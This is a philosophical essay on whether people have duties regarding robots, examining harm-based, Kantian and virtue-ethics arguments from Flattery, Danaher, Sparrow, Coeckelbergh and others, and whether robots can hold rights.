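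The usual alternative is to weigh expected harm, which means multiplying each possible effect by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a legislator guesses robot abuse has a 30 per cent probability of causing 50 extra assaults a year, a 10 per cent probability of preventing 50, and a 60 per cent probability of having no effect. She should then expect 0.3 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 = 10 extra assaults a year, and can weigh that against the drawbacks of a ban. If she swapped the first two probabilities, she should expect 10 fewer assaults and not ban the abuse. This method avoids the contradiction, but it is only as reliable as the guesses, so two sensible legislators who have read the same inconclusive studies could reach opposite conclusions.

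Anderson's standard looks more plausible in its original setting. She favours the approach of the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several basic duties, each of which can give way to a stronger one. If she means "any chance" to establish only a duty of this type, a slight risk would give people a reason to act that other duties could override. The precaution she wants would also burden people very little. Engineers would leave out a rule that makes a robot dismantle itself on a bully's orders, and even someone who weighs expected harm could agree to that on weak evidence. Sending police to a man's house because he beats his robot dog would require much stronger evidence.

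### Beer and police work

An anonymous referee for Flattery raised a related worry. If people ought to avoid whatever makes them more likely to treat others badly, and that is enough to justify a ban, then the law should also ban having more than one or two alcoholic drinks and working in stressful jobs. Flattery gives policing as an example of such a job, citing an article about domestic abuse by officers. Almost everyone would think these bans go too far.

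Flattery replies that the most worrying robots are those that look and act very much like humans or other sentient animals, so the argument gives no reason to ban all use of robots, "let alone pilsners and police officers." He adds that the objection applies equally to the argument about animals, to indirect arguments in general, and to many other moral principles. He says that how much of morality to turn into law is a hard question, and he doesn't try to settle it.

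The point about different robots doesn't answer the objection, because it only narrows the range of robots that premise 1 covers. The problem is premise 2, which applies to anything that makes people more likely to behave badly. Flattery is right, though, that many principles would be absurd if people turned them directly into law. For example, people ought to keep their promises to friends, but courts shouldn't enforce every promise to come to dinner.

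A defender can say more than this by weighing risks against benefits. A town without police would be more dangerous than one with stressed officers, and people enjoy drinking together. Beating a robot dog has no comparable value, so a smaller risk is enough to count against it. She can also model her proposal on alcohol law, which mostly leaves drinkers alone and intervenes where the danger is greatest, such as when they drive. A similar approach to robots might keep lifelike ones away from people convicted of violence and leave everyone else alone.

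A weakness of this reply is that drink is known to make some people violent, whereas nobody has shown that beating robots does. A country that allows heavy drinking despite a known risk needs a reason to forbid beating robots because of an unproven one. Someone who rests her whole case on harm to people can't give the natural reason, that drinking with friends is an innocent pleasure and beating something that whimpers is a nasty one, because that is a judgement about the pleasures and not about the danger. She can say only that people would miss drinking more than they would miss beating robots.

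### Building fewer robots that seem to feel

Flattery's own main worry is that lifelike robots, unlike drinkers' tempers, are a danger that manufacturers would be adding on purpose. A law to protect the robots would protect the things that put people at risk. If the aim is to keep people safe, he argues, the default should be to produce no such robots, or as few as possible, because this would reduce the risk more effectively than protecting them afterwards. It would also avoid a new and contentious type of law, and he thinks social stability is worth preserving where possible. He thinks anyone who accepts Anderson's strong precaution should apply it before the robots are made, if she can.

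Suppose, using the invented figures, that a law against robot abuse persuades half of the 50,000 abusers to stop, and that their chance of assaulting someone then returns to 1.0 per cent. There would still be 25 extra assaults a year, compared with none if nobody had built the robots. The comparison reverses if abusing robots makes people less likely to assault others, so this proposal depends on the facts in the same way as the duty itself.

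Under Flattery's principle, "Minimize Sentient Appearance", designers should, other things being equal, make the robots people deal with look and act as little like sentient beings as possible. He contrasts this with Boden and colleagues' rule that a robot's machine nature should be transparent so that companies cannot exploit vulnerable users. A see-through panel showing the circuits would satisfy Boden's rule by correcting false beliefs, but it would not satisfy Flattery's, because he thinks a robot that cries out will trigger people's reactions even when they can see the wiring. His principle therefore goes further than Boden's only if he is right that these reactions carry over regardless of belief.

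The principle doesn't cover everything that people are fond of. Some owners treat their robot vacuum cleaners as pets, and in the 1970s many people kept pet rocks. Flattery thinks people choose to treat objects this way, and he is concerned with reactions they cannot help. The principle therefore doesn't require companies to stop making robot vacuum cleaners just because a few customers name them.

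He also allows exceptions where there are strong moral reasons for them. A robot in a hospital or care home may need some lifelike features to do its work. Other lifelike robots might help people to improve their character when nothing else is practical. He mentions Moxie, a robot meant to help children's social and emotional development, as a possible early example, though he says it is too soon to judge the results. These exceptions change the purpose of robot protection. If designers followed the principle, most of the remaining lifelike robots would be ones that somebody had a good reason to build, and a law against abusing them would be a second precaution, for risks that remained after the first.

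Flattery says that no such principle could apply to animals, because they are "neither our products nor our choice". Kant thought that dealing with animals carried a moral risk, but he had to work around it because the animals already existed. The quoted description plainly fits foxes and crows, but it fits dogs less well, since people have bred them for thousands of years and could stop. Kant's own example was an old dog. For pets, the contrast with robots is therefore one of degree.

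### Danaher on sex robots and the criminal law

Criminal law is a good test of how much uncertain harm can justify, because it imposes the heaviest penalties. In *Robotic Rape and Robotic Child Sexual Abuse*, Danaher (2017) asks whether the law should ban using robots to act out these crimes. He assumes that the robots are not persons and that nobody can wrong them. He begins with what he calls purely robotic acts, which by definition do not change how likely the user is to do the same to a human being. These acts are a version of the private case in which the robot is of a different type and there is no danger to people.

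Danaher argues that the criminal law can properly regulate some wrongful conduct even if it harms nobody else. He argues that these acts qualify because of how they bear on the user's moral character and what they mean in a society where rape is common. He presents this as a tentative case that other considerations could defeat. In a blog post about the article, he admits that he balks at its apparently anti-liberal side.

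Danaher considers effects on people only after this. If using the robots makes real attacks significantly more likely, the case for a ban gets stronger, and even liberals who think the law should only prevent harm to others can support it. The case fails if using them makes real attacks significantly less likely. The acts with robots would still be wrong, but Danaher thinks any reduction in real rape and child abuse would be worth it because those are much worse. He wants researchers to study this possibility, and notes that some people already advocate chemical castration for offenders, which is far more invasive than letting them use a robot.

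He expects the evidence to be ambiguous instead. His nearest comparison is pornography. Some studies link misogynist material to greater tolerance of sexual aggression, while others find a minimal link or even fewer sex crimes where pornography is more common. Research on child pornography and later abuse is also mixed. If research on robots turns out the same way, Danaher's original case still holds because it never relied on harm, but someone who relies only on harm would have no other argument.

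Danaher does offer one argument that she might use. He borrows it from the legal philosopher Leslie Green, who points out that fear of rape leads even women who have never been attacked to avoid certain places and think about how men will react to their clothes. Green thinks the law can improve the attitudes behind this by encouraging men to look for clear signs of consent. Danaher suggests that banning robots that mimic refusal could help, as could requiring any sex robot to signal consent before use. He thinks we should not risk worsening attitudes to consent, even without strong evidence that the robots affect the number of rapes.

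This is close to Anderson's standard, and it raises the same question. Danaher says he does not assume a strong link between robots and real attacks, but he does need a link between robots, or laws about them, and what men think about consent. This is also a psychological claim, and he has no direct evidence for it. A modest probability of harm may be enough to justify a ban, because the harm is serious and a manufacturer loses little of value if it cannot sell a robot that acts out refusal. Danaher himself calls this only a weak reason for a ban.

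Danaher also considers the objection that catching users would mean watching people in their homes. He replies that surveillance is already widespread and that sex robots will probably connect to the internet, though he grants that this may not be a good thing. But the fact that the authorities could easily spy on people's bedrooms is hardly a reason to think that doing so would do little harm. He makes a better suggestion when he says that the law could target manufacturers and suppliers, as many countries do with illegal drugs. He thinks prison would probably be disproportionate, and mentions fines, therapy or education. Danaher and Flattery start from different premises, but both find it easier to justify rules for the people who make and sell the robots than for the person who uses one at home.

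British prosecutors have acted against buyers of child sex dolls without any evidence about the dolls' effects. According to BioEdge's *How is the law going to deal with child sex robots?*, the Crown Prosecution Service became alarmed about imports of the dolls in 2017 and successfully prosecuted several buyers under an 1876 customs law against importing obscene items. That law covers what crosses the border, whatever the buyer goes on to do. In *Child sex dolls and robots*, Chatterjee instead proposes new offences for Britain based on harm. Chatterjee finds the same range of restrictions difficult to justify for dolls or robots that are fantasy creations, and would exempt those that people make themselves and intend only for private use, even though most people find such objects repugnant.

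### The man at home

On the harm version, the man who beats his robot dog in private does wrong if this makes him enough of a danger to other people. He can't easily find out whether it does, since he wouldn't notice if his chance of assaulting someone rose from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent. If the pessimistic figures were right and he were a typical case, he would have some reason to stop, and his enjoyment would be a poor reason to go on. He could be at fault for taking the risk even if he never hit anyone. But there is no good evidence for the pessimistic figures, so a defender who appeals only to harm can tell him that he may be running a small risk for no good purpose, but not, with any confidence, that he is doing wrong. She also has little basis for a law against it.

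Kant's duty to oneself gives her further grounds for criticising the man. On the capacity reading, she would still need evidence that the beatings had dulled his sympathy, but not that he would go on to treat anyone worse. He also could not defend himself by showing that the beatings made him safer to live with, which would be a complete defence on the harm version.

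## Resting the argument on character

A man who beats his robot dog but is gentle with everyone else can still be criticised for his character. Virtue ethicists, whose tradition goes back to Aristotle, start from the lasting traits a person should have, such as kindness, and those he should try to lose, such as cruelty. They judge an act partly by what sort of person would do it, so the beating could be wrong even if no person or animal is ever worse off because of it.

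A defender of the argument from character may mean that beating a robot *reveals* a vice the person already has, or that it *forms* a vice in him. The forming claim is about cause and effect, so it needs evidence that mistreating robots makes people crueller. The revealing claim doesn't need that evidence. A snobbish letter, for example, shows that its writer is a snob whether or not writing it made him any worse. A virtue ethicist can object to the beating even if it is only a symptom of cruelty, because she thinks that acting out of cruelty is a failing even when it does no damage.

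### The case for calling it cruelty

Robert Sparrow defends the revealing version in *Robots, rape, and representation* (2017) and again in his 2020 paper on virtue and vice. He keeps the claim that cruelty to robots carries over to people, which he finds convincing in the earlier paper because someone who links a simulated crime with pleasure may be training himself to want the real one. But opinion on media violence is so divided that he wants an argument that even people who doubt such effects could accept.

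Sparrow begins with three imaginary cases. In the first, a man grows more and more enraged as he beats a robot dog, which flinches, cowers and cries out, and he finally "kills" it with a baseball bat. He bought the robot for this purpose. In the second, a man has two robot butlers, one white and one black. He is always polite to the white one, but he swears at the black one and sometimes beats it viciously. In the third, your former partner builds a robot that looks like you, then sexually assaults it. Sparrow expects many people to find something wrong in all three cases, although none of the robots feels anything. He doubts that the wrong in the third is just the distress it would cause you, because you might never find out, and you would probably not have reason to be so upset unless the act were already wrong.

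Some of these cases are better evidence than others. The two butlers apparently differ only in colour, so it is hard to explain the man's conduct except by his attitude to black people. The robot that looks like a former partner depicts a real person, who may have a complaint about what someone does with her likeness. The robot dog need not depict any particular dog, and the man with the bat could be furious about his job and hitting the nearest thing. Of the three, his case is the closest to the private case, and it shows the least about his state of mind.

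Sparrow connects the beating to a vice by arguing that character consists partly of thoughts, emotions and fantasies. A kind person helps people, but she is also glad to hear that somebody else has helped, and wishes she could help when she can't. In the same way, he thinks, enjoying the "torture" of a robot can be cruel in itself, because only a cruel person would enjoy it. The 2017 paper adds that character shows only over time, so the criticism applies most clearly to someone who mistreats robots over a long period and takes pleasure in it, and hardly applies to a man who kicks his robot once after a bad day.

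### What an act on a robot represents

Hitting a machine is not normally cruel, however much someone enjoys it. Sparrow therefore needs a link between the robot and the creature it resembles, and he finds one in representation. His main example is a sex robot in the shape of a woman that says no and struggles. Strictly speaking, he says, nobody can rape it, because it can neither give nor refuse consent. But designing those responses, or seeking them out, would be pointless unless the scene referred to the rape of a woman, so what the user does represents that crime.

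The user might object that the robot doesn't represent anyone and that he desires it as a robot. Sparrow answers that a person can't decide alone what his actions mean, just as a speaker can't make a word mean whatever he likes. Their meaning depends on what other members of his community would conclude from seeing or hearing about them. As long as people who desire robots as robots are a small minority, their acts will keep the meaning that everyone else gives them.

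This is a good answer if the charge is that the act insults women, but a weaker one if the charge is that the user has a vice. A visitor who wipes his boots on a cloth he doesn't recognise as the national flag may have done something insulting, but he has not shown contempt for the country. If vices consist partly of desires and pleasures, what the user desires must count for more than what his neighbours would assume. So a man who beats a robot dog shows a vice only if the act represents beating a real dog and he enjoys it *as* that.

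Sparrow thinks designers can avoid the problem by making sex robots look enough like machines that using one represents only the use of a machine. He also judges the designers of a robot meant for rape more harshly than the person who uses it. Building one takes a team, money and months of deliberate thought, so in his view it expresses much more contempt for women than using one does.

### Recognition and the growth of habits

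Representation alone doesn't explain why robots matter more than pictures. A drawing of a dog represents a dog, but tearing it up seems less disturbing than beating a robot dog that looks up when its owner comes in. In *Sympathy for Dolores*, Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) explain the difference with social recognition theory, which studies how people acknowledge one another as persons. A social robot responds to its user as though it recognised him, and he responds to it as though it were a person. Cappuccio and his colleagues call such a robot a pseudo-person and think ordinary tools never become one.

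Their argument uses both forms of the claim about character. They argue that mistreating a robot is blameworthy, first because it reveals a moral defect, and second because it strengthens that defect and sets an example others may copy. They describe the damage to the abuser as a kind of self-harm. They worry most about insecure people, because someone with complete control over a humanlike machine may discover and indulge inclinations he never suspected he had. They also think knowing the robot is an inanimate tool doesn't protect him, because these habits of feeling form before he reflects.

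The claim that beating a robot damages a person's character needs less evidence than the claim that cruelty to robots carries over to people, because it doesn't require the person to treat anyone worse. But it does require their pity to weaken as they keep overriding it, and the robot experiments have not tested that. Cappuccio and colleagues say that systematic long-term studies of people and robots are lacking, so for now the argument from character has to rest on what beating a robot reveals about a person's character.

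### Why kindness to a robot might not be a virtue

If a man can be cruel to a robot dog, it seems he can also be kind to one. Cappuccio and colleagues accept this and say that robots give people chances to cultivate virtues as well as vices. Sparrow disagrees. He imagines someone who pats his robot dog every day, takes it for "walks", gives it "treats" and speaks to it in a kind voice, and Sparrow finds nothing to admire in this. He calls the asymmetry between cruelty and kindness puzzling and offers two explanations.

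People judge attempted murder to be nearly as bad as murder, even when the attempt was hopeless. They give less credit for failed attempts to help, and if someone's way of helping is absurd enough, they start to doubt that he wanted to help at all. Sparrow thinks this suspicion is sensible because, as Aristotle observed, there are more ways to be bad than good, and because a community suffers more from overlooking a vice than from overlooking a virtue. Cruelty and kindness to a robot are both bound to fail, but the cruelty can still be evidence of a cruel disposition, while the failure of the kindness counts against calling it kindness.

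The other explanation goes further, concluding that such kindness isn't virtuous. Aristotle held that every virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes understanding what makes a human life good and how the world works. Kindness aims at making somebody better off, so a kind person has to know whom she can benefit. Anyone who is kind to a robot has either missed the fact that it can't benefit or pushed that fact aside, and Sparrow thinks that virtue rules out this sort of self-deception. A person can still be vicious while deceived in this way, because cruelty doesn't require practical wisdom.

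He allows some exceptions. A woman who winces when she sees someone kick a robot dog may be showing concern for real dogs, which is to her credit. And someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a live dog might show it real kindness, unless practical wisdom depends on the facts rather than on what that person could have known.

Both explanations work best for people who are confused about robots. A would-be murderer who shoots at a pile of pillows is to blame because he believes his enemy is under the blanket. The man in the private case knows that nobody is there, so he is not trying to hurt anything. A tender owner may be just as clear-headed, like a father who pours tea for his daughter's teddy bear while knowing it is a toy. To judge people like these, we have to ask what their enjoyment of pretending to be cruel or kind reveals about their character. A defender of the asymmetry could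 answer that enjoying the appearance of pain is already a fault, whereas anyone can enjoy seeing himself as kind, even if he never helps others. That answer seems partly right, but it rests on pleasure and no longer on practical wisdom.

### Objections to the asymmetry

Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, disputes nearly every step of Sparrow's argument. He first argues that even if people are quicker to condemn than to praise, it doesn't follow that they should be, and that more praise for kindness would help people become kind. But Sparrow also argued that suspicion is justified because unnoticed vice does more damage, and Coeckelbergh does not address that reason.

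Coeckelbergh then argues that vice needs knowledge too. If a vice is a habit of deliberately doing wrong, the vicious person must understand what he is doing and why it is bad. If he doesn't, we should excuse him. Ignorance would then prevent vice as much as it prevents virtue. This is too generous to vicious people. A bully is still a bully if he thinks that it is all a joke or that his victim deserves it, as bullies often do. He needs to know what will hurt, but not to have a sound view of the good life.

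Coeckelbergh's point about practice is stronger. Someone could be gentle with a robot to practise being gentle with people, knowing that she is only practising, much as a pilot trains in a simulator. Sparrow can grant that a person might become kind in this way, since he denies only that the practice is itself kindness. Coeckelbergh replies that the person is really training kindness, just as the pilot is really training to fly. But training to do something is different from doing it, so this reply doesn't show that the practice is itself kindness. The comparison also assumes that habits formed on robots carry over to people, which is the claim Sparrow hoped to avoid relying on.

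Someone may know that a robot is a machine but wrongly believe that it is intelligent, when in fact an operator is steering it. Coeckelbergh says that if one false belief were enough to keep her kindness from being a virtue, a person who cares for an animal while holding one mistaken belief about it would not be kind either. Sparrow could reply that the only beliefs that matter are those about whether the creature can benefit. Coeckelbergh anticipates something like this and asks about a person who is kind to robots because she believes that kindness leads to more kindness. Her belief is about people in general, and it is unclear whether it would have to be true for her kindness to be a virtue.

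The most serious objection concerns consequences. According to Sparrow, we can be cruel to a robot even though nobody suffers, but we can't be kind to one because nobody benefits. Coeckelbergh points out that if the effect on the recipient matters, virtue ethics no longer frees us from arguing about consequences or about what robots can feel. He thinks consequences do matter to virtue, and doubts that it would make sense to call an isolated agent who can't affect anything virtuous. Sparrow could answer that kindness requires only the *aim* of benefiting someone. But then cruelty should require the aim of hurting someone, and the man who beats his robot dog has no such aim. Sparrow can keep the asymmetry only if taking a certain kind of pleasure in an act is enough to make it cruel, while no pleasure is enough to make an act kind.

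Finally, Coeckelbergh asks who gets to say what is real. Companies market robots as companions and friends, while critics insist that they are just machines. White men long denied that women, other races and animals had needs worth considering, so he wants to allow that we may be wrong about robots too. He also suggests that a robot's reality, and the reality of kindness towards it, may depend partly on language and social practice. This history is a good reason to take care with any machine that might feel. It doesn't apply to a robot dog that feels nothing, because patting the dog does it no good, however people come to talk about it.

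### A survey of what observers think

Sparrow admitted that he had not tested how many people share his intuition, though audiences at his talks often seemed to. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Bartneck and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiment on the question. It used forty short stories about people and robots, in which the behaviour ranged over ten levels from highly impermissible to highly admirable. At the second level, Grace trips a cleaning robot and laughs when it falls. At the eighth, Emma shares her umbrella with a robot that must not get wet. Each of the 146 participants, all US adults, read four stories from a single level. They rated the main character's prudence, justice, courage and temperance, and then how permissible the behaviour was.

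If observers judge as Sparrow does, bad behaviour should lower a character's virtue scores more than equally good behaviour raises them. Wang and colleagues found no sign of this. A cubic curve, which they class as symmetrical, best fitted the relation between permissibility and virtue, and they conclude that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty. The average scores fit that conclusion. On a scale from 1 to 10, characters at the worst level averaged about 3.1 for virtue and those at the best level about 7.9, both about 2.4 points from the midpoint.

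The permissibility ratings are weak evidence, however. They combine three questions, about whether the behaviour was permissible, whether it was right, and how much praise or blame it deserved. Answers to such similar questions ought to agree closely, but Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was only 0.288, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Ratings this noisy could easily hide a real asymmetry. The shape of the curve doesn't show whether there is one either, because every cubic is symmetrical about its inflection point, wherever that falls on the scale. And someone who gives little credit for kindness to robots would probably give lower ratings to both the deed and the person who did it, so comparing the two ratings would not reveal her reluctance to give credit.

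Many of the stories also involve people. In one of the worst, Sam removes a robot's safety limits and it injures a worker. In one of the best, Ben insists on paying for his shopping when a faulty robot cashier offers him money instead. Participants may have been judging Sam's recklessness and Ben's honesty rather than how they treated the robots.

Even a flawless survey would measure only what observers think. Sparrow claims that people are *right* to withhold praise, and a majority could be mistaken about that. The result still matters somewhat, because he addresses his explanation mainly to readers who share his intuition, and if Wang and colleagues are correct, fewer people share it than he supposed.

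### A duty to oneself to become virtuous

The man with the robot dog may have a fault, but nobody has yet said that he breaks a duty. In *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, Svoboda (2014) shows how a fault of character could be a breach of duty. He writes about animals and plants, starting from Kant. He argues that if cruelty to animals matters only because it makes people more likely to mistreat each other, then avoiding it is good advice rather than a duty. Someone without sympathy can still do everything he owes to other people, so losing it makes those duties harder to fulfil but doesn't violate them.

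Svoboda therefore relies on a duty to oneself. In paraphrase:

1. A person owes it to himself to adopt the aim of developing virtuous dispositions.
2. He may not act in ways that conflict with this aim, so he may not erode his virtues or develop vices.
3. Knowingly causing unnecessary harm to an animal or plant does one or the other. Harm is unnecessary if its purpose is trivial, or if some reasonable and less harmful means would do.
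4. So he may not knowingly cause such harm.

Svoboda tests this on a man who has trained himself to separate humans sharply from all other creatures, and who tortures kittens for fun without becoming any more dangerous to people. An argument from risk gives this man no reason to stop. Svoboda says the man still has a reason, because the torture erodes his benevolence. This claim belongs with the forming version because it concerns what cruelty does to the person who commits it. Svoboda finds it plausible but offers no evidence that a man so well trained still has any benevolence towards kittens.

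Robots fall outside step 3 because they are not organisms and nothing harms them in the relevant sense. A defender would have to claim that *acting out* unnecessary harm also erodes virtue, and Svoboda's reply to another objection makes that claim harder to support. He answers the objection that sparing animals for the sake of one's own virtue is selfish by arguing that nobody becomes benevolent without sincere concern for the well-being of others, just as nobody becomes a good friend while ignoring what the friend needs. A robot has no well-being to be concerned about, so being gentle with it can't build benevolence in the way he describes. It is then unclear why being rough with it should erode benevolence.

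Svoboda's view is Kantian about the source of the duty, since it rests on a duty to perfect oneself morally, but it doesn't depend on Kant's view of which beings have moral status. He defines a direct duty as owing something to a being, without requiring that the being have a will that can bind us, and he doesn't claim in any of the four steps that only rational agents have moral status. A defender who believes that people owe duties directly to dogs could therefore accept every step and keep that belief. But she would have to believe in duties to oneself, and explain why the man can't release himself from them. If she is unwilling to do that, she can follow Sparrow and say that the man has a fault without saying that he owes it to himself to correct it.

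### Acted cruelty

The actor who plays Cornwall in *King Lear* pretends to put out an old man's eyes every night, and may enjoy it. Nobody thinks he is cruel, because no one suffers and he knows it. The man with the robot dog also knows that his robot doesn't suffer, so an argument from character has to explain why he is cruel if the actor is not.

Sparrow reports that some philosophers would not blame someone who beats a robot dog. Kershnar holds that enjoying fantasies of immoral acts need not reflect badly on anyone's character. Others speak of a "magic circle" around play and fiction, within which ordinary moral judgements don't apply. Sparrow has some sympathy with this, because art would be fraught if every desire it stirred counted as a commitment. But he points out that people condemn racist representations, and he sees no good reason to excuse sexist ones. These examples show that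 the exemption for play and fiction has limits, but not that it excludes beating a robot dog, which doesn't insult actual people as a racist cartoon does.

Cappuccio and colleagues would look at what beating a robot requires of its owner. They think that forcibly suppressing the social responses a robot invites is neither virtuous nor effective. An actor who beats a colleague on stage can go for a drink with him afterwards, but a robot never stops playing its part, so its owner has to suppress his pity each time. This may be true of an owner who feels pity, but it doesn't apply to one who feels none because he has always thought of the robot as just a machine.

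A better reply is to ask what the man enjoys. Suppose someone switches off the robot's sounds and movements. If he goes on hitting it as happily as before, he only wanted something to hit. If he loses interest and enjoys it again when the whimpering returns, he liked the appearance of pain. Now suppose he learns that the robot can feel after all. If he carries on, he is cruel in the ordinary sense, and he was cruel before he found out. If he stops in horror, his pleasure depended on knowing that nobody was hurt, as it does for most people who enjoy horror films.

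The difficult case is a man who wants a robot to whimper but would stop at once if its pain were real. If cruelty is a willingness to hurt real victims, he is not cruel. Sparrow can still call him cruel, because he counts pleasures and fantasies as part of character. Fans of horror films or violent games usually also enjoy a plot, a contest or some skill, whereas this man enjoys only the look of a helpless creature in pain. That seems enough to think less of him, though calling him cruel without qualification would ignore that he would never hurt a real dog.

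### What the man enjoys

The private case leaves out the man's reasons, and the verdict of the argument from character depends on them. A single angry outburst shows that he has a temper, but beating the robot every evening because he likes to hear it whimper shows a real fault, even if he were a castaway with nobody left to hurt. He can excuse himself by showing that he was after something else, such as exercise, but not by showing that he is gentle at home, or even that the beatings make him gentler. This makes character an awkward basis for the criminal law that Danaher tentatively defends, since a court would have to establish what the man enjoyed, which is hard for other people to check.

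A defender who takes this route can give up Kant's view of who has moral status, but she needs a theory of character on which feelings can be faults even if they never lead to anything. She must also hold that fantasies can reflect on character, so that enjoying the appearance of pain can count against someone who would never cause it. The same view applies well beyond robots. Sparrow allows that a person who enjoys poring over true-crime accounts of murder may be vicious, and the same would hold for a player who tortures video game characters purely to watch them writhe. If she wants to criticise the man with the robot dog but not the reader or the player, she has to explain what moral difference the robot's body makes.

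## From a duty about robots to a right held by robots

Even if a defender convinces everyone that the man should stop beating his robot dog, either because he endangers people or because of what he enjoys, she has not shown that the robot has a right. People ought not to leave broken glass on a beach, but the glass has no right to be picked up. To get from "we ought not to abuse robots" to "robots have rights", she has to say what a right is.

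### What it takes to have a right

Flattery stays neutral between philosophical theories of rights and counts any protection a community gives a being as a right, even if the protection is informal. His examples are a tenant who may use a parking space because the landlord offers it, and the custom that lets someone wear doctoral robes at a university ceremony. He says that if we have strong moral reasons not to treat a being in a certain way, we might have a reason to give it a right against that treatment. The indirect argument easily yields rights in this sense, because a community that forbids people to beat lifelike robots has given the robots a protection, and so a right.

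By this standard, an old oak also has a right if the council forbids its owner to cut it down. Flattery's own examples all involve people, which makes his definition look more demanding than it is. Most people mean something stronger by "a right". If a tenant has a right to her deposit, the landlord owes the money *to her*, and he wrongs her if he keeps it. Philosophers call this stronger kind of right a claim, and they have two main theories about who can hold one.

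According to the interest theory, a being holds a claim when its own welfare is a good enough reason to put someone else under a duty. A baby has a claim to food because hunger is bad for it. A robot that feels nothing has no welfare that could be the reason for a duty. In the harm version of the indirect argument, the reason is other people's safety, so if anyone has a claim that the man stop beating his robot dog, it is his family and neighbours. The character version doesn't give even them a claim, because the man may have a fault of character without putting anyone's welfare at risk.

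Having goals does not seem enough to give a robot interests, though a defender might argue that it is. A robot vacuum cleaner has the goal of finishing the carpet, but nobody wrongs it by closing the door. Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, points out that a robot minds failing at a goal only if its designers programmed it to find failure distressing, and she sees no reason why they should. Even if a robot's goals did count as interests, its claim would rest on those goals, and how its owner treats other people would be irrelevant.

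The will theory instead gives the claim to whoever controls the duty. A lender has a claim to repayment because she can insist on it, postpone it or forgive the debt. A robot dog cannot do any of these things. Neither can a baby, and many philosophers count that against the theory. Defenders of the theory can reply that parents exercise the baby's claims on its behalf. A court could also appoint a guardian for a robot dog, but a baby's guardian considers what would be good for the baby, and a robot dog has no good of its own to consider. A more capable robot might one day make agreements and release people from them. If that were enough for a claim, the claim would rest on the robot's own abilities and, again, not on the indirect argument.

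The conditions that would end the duty also show that the robot does not hold the claim. If the manufacturer sent out an update that removed the yelp and the flinch, the robot would no longer look as if anyone could hurt it. The indirect argument would then stop protecting it, although nothing that could matter to the robot would have changed. Every robot would also lose its protection if researchers proved that beating robots has no effect on anyone's behaviour or character. A tenant, by contrast, still has a claim to her deposit even if landlords who keep deposits turn out to be kind to everyone else.

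### What a defender gains by giving up Kant

Kant's theory may supply duties *about* robots, but strict Kantians cannot say that robots have claims. They hold that a person can owe a duty only to a being whose will can bind him, so neither a dog nor a robot dog can have a claim against anybody.

A community of strict Kantians could still give animals rights in Flattery's weaker sense by passing laws against animal abuse. They would have to justify these laws by the danger that cruel owners pose to other people, which means relying on the risk reading of Kant's argument. Kant put the duty regarding animals in his *Doctrine of Virtue*, and he held that other people may not force anyone to fulfil duties of virtue, so his followers could not pass the laws simply to make owners look after their own moral health.

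Giving up Kant's theory removes this obstacle to claims, but the robot must still meet whatever condition replaces rational agency. If that condition is sentience, real dogs gain claims against their owners but robot dogs do not. Robot dogs also gain no claims if the condition is the capacity to control a duty. A defender could choose a condition that robot dogs do meet, such as behaving as if in pain, but she would then have a direct argument and no longer need the indirect one.

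Legal rights can be created before philosophers agree on who should have them. In *The Rights of Machines*, a paper about robots that care for patients at home, Gunkel notes that corporations are not human beings but are legal persons with rights under national and international law. In 2017 Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot made by Hanson Robotics. Flattery remarks that if the country takes this seriously, Sophia presumably has the same rights as its human citizens. The indirect argument would support very few of these rights. Refusing a robot a passport, for example, does not look like hurting it, so there is little reason to fear that officials who do so will grow callous.

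A legislature could make robots legal persons with guardians who sue anyone that abuses them. If this were the best way to keep people safe, the indirect argument would support it. But a simple ban on the abuse would achieve much the same thing, and nobody would have to decide who should spend the damages. The ban could also coexist with a law declaring that no AI system can be a legal person, just as most countries protect dogs from cruelty without treating them as persons.

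### The objection that these are not real rights

Several philosophers object that the indirect argument bases moral consideration for robots only on facts about humans. In passages that Flattery quotes, Mark Coeckelbergh appeals to the intuition that the reason for giving a being moral consideration should lie at least partly in that being, not in "our own well-being or our own moral status alone". John-Stewart Gordon says the argument's great weakness is that "the object of morality itself is not granted any moral claim". David Gunkel says that Darling's proposal to protect social robots for our sake "remains thoroughly anthropocentric and instrumentalizes others".

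Flattery replies that these critics ignore the argument's assumptions, which are that moral status depends on an inner property, that this property is sentience, and that robots lack it. Given these assumptions, a robot is not an "other" whom anyone could use as a mere instrument. The argument also doesn't deny the object of morality a moral claim, because its object was always human beings. Flattery accepts that reasonable people can doubt the assumptions, but thinks it unfair to reject an argument merely because it depends on them.

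Gunkel's charge fails because using someone as an instrument is wrong only if there is someone being used, and a robot that feels nothing is not exploited by a rule that protects it for other people's benefit. But Flattery accepts Gordon's complaint that the robot gets no claim, and explains why it should not have one. He therefore concedes that the man who beats his robot dog does not wrong it and owes it no apology. The robot has a right only in the sense in which the oak has one.

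The concession matters little if a defender only wants people to stop abusing robots, but it matters more if she was relying on people's feelings as evidence. Many people who dislike seeing someone kick a robot feel that the *robot* deserves better. According to the indirect argument, this feeling helps keep them kind, but they are wrong that the robot deserves better. So a defender cannot cite the feeling to show that robots have rights, though she might cite similar feelings about dogs to show that dogs do.

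Someone who bases moral status on sentience may still find the critics persuasive, because they are right about real dogs. A law that protected dogs only to keep their owners gentle would ignore the main reason to protect them, which is that beating hurts them. Beating does not hurt a robot dog, so this objection does not apply to a law that protects robot dogs for the same purpose.

### The relational view

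Coeckelbergh and Gunkel would not accept that last sentence, because they think it is a mistake to look for an inner property at all. Gunkel argues that philosophers have never agreed on which property matters, and have proposed reason, speech, consciousness and the capacity to suffer at different times. Even if they agreed, he says, nobody could be certain which beings have it, because most of the candidates are states of mind that other people can't observe. His example is Simroid, a robot patient for training dentists, which cries out when a student "hurts" it. We may insist that it only simulates pain, but he thinks we can't strictly prove that an animal, or even another person, does more than that. He also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who concluded that nobody can make a computer that feels pain, because we have not been able to decide what pain is.

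The two philosophers propose starting from relationships instead. In *Should violence against robots be banned?*, Mamak (2022) quotes Gunkel's statement that moral status depends on "empirically observable, extrinsic relationships" rather than on properties identified in advance. A care robot that an old woman greets every morning might then have moral standing that an identical robot in a warehouse lacks.

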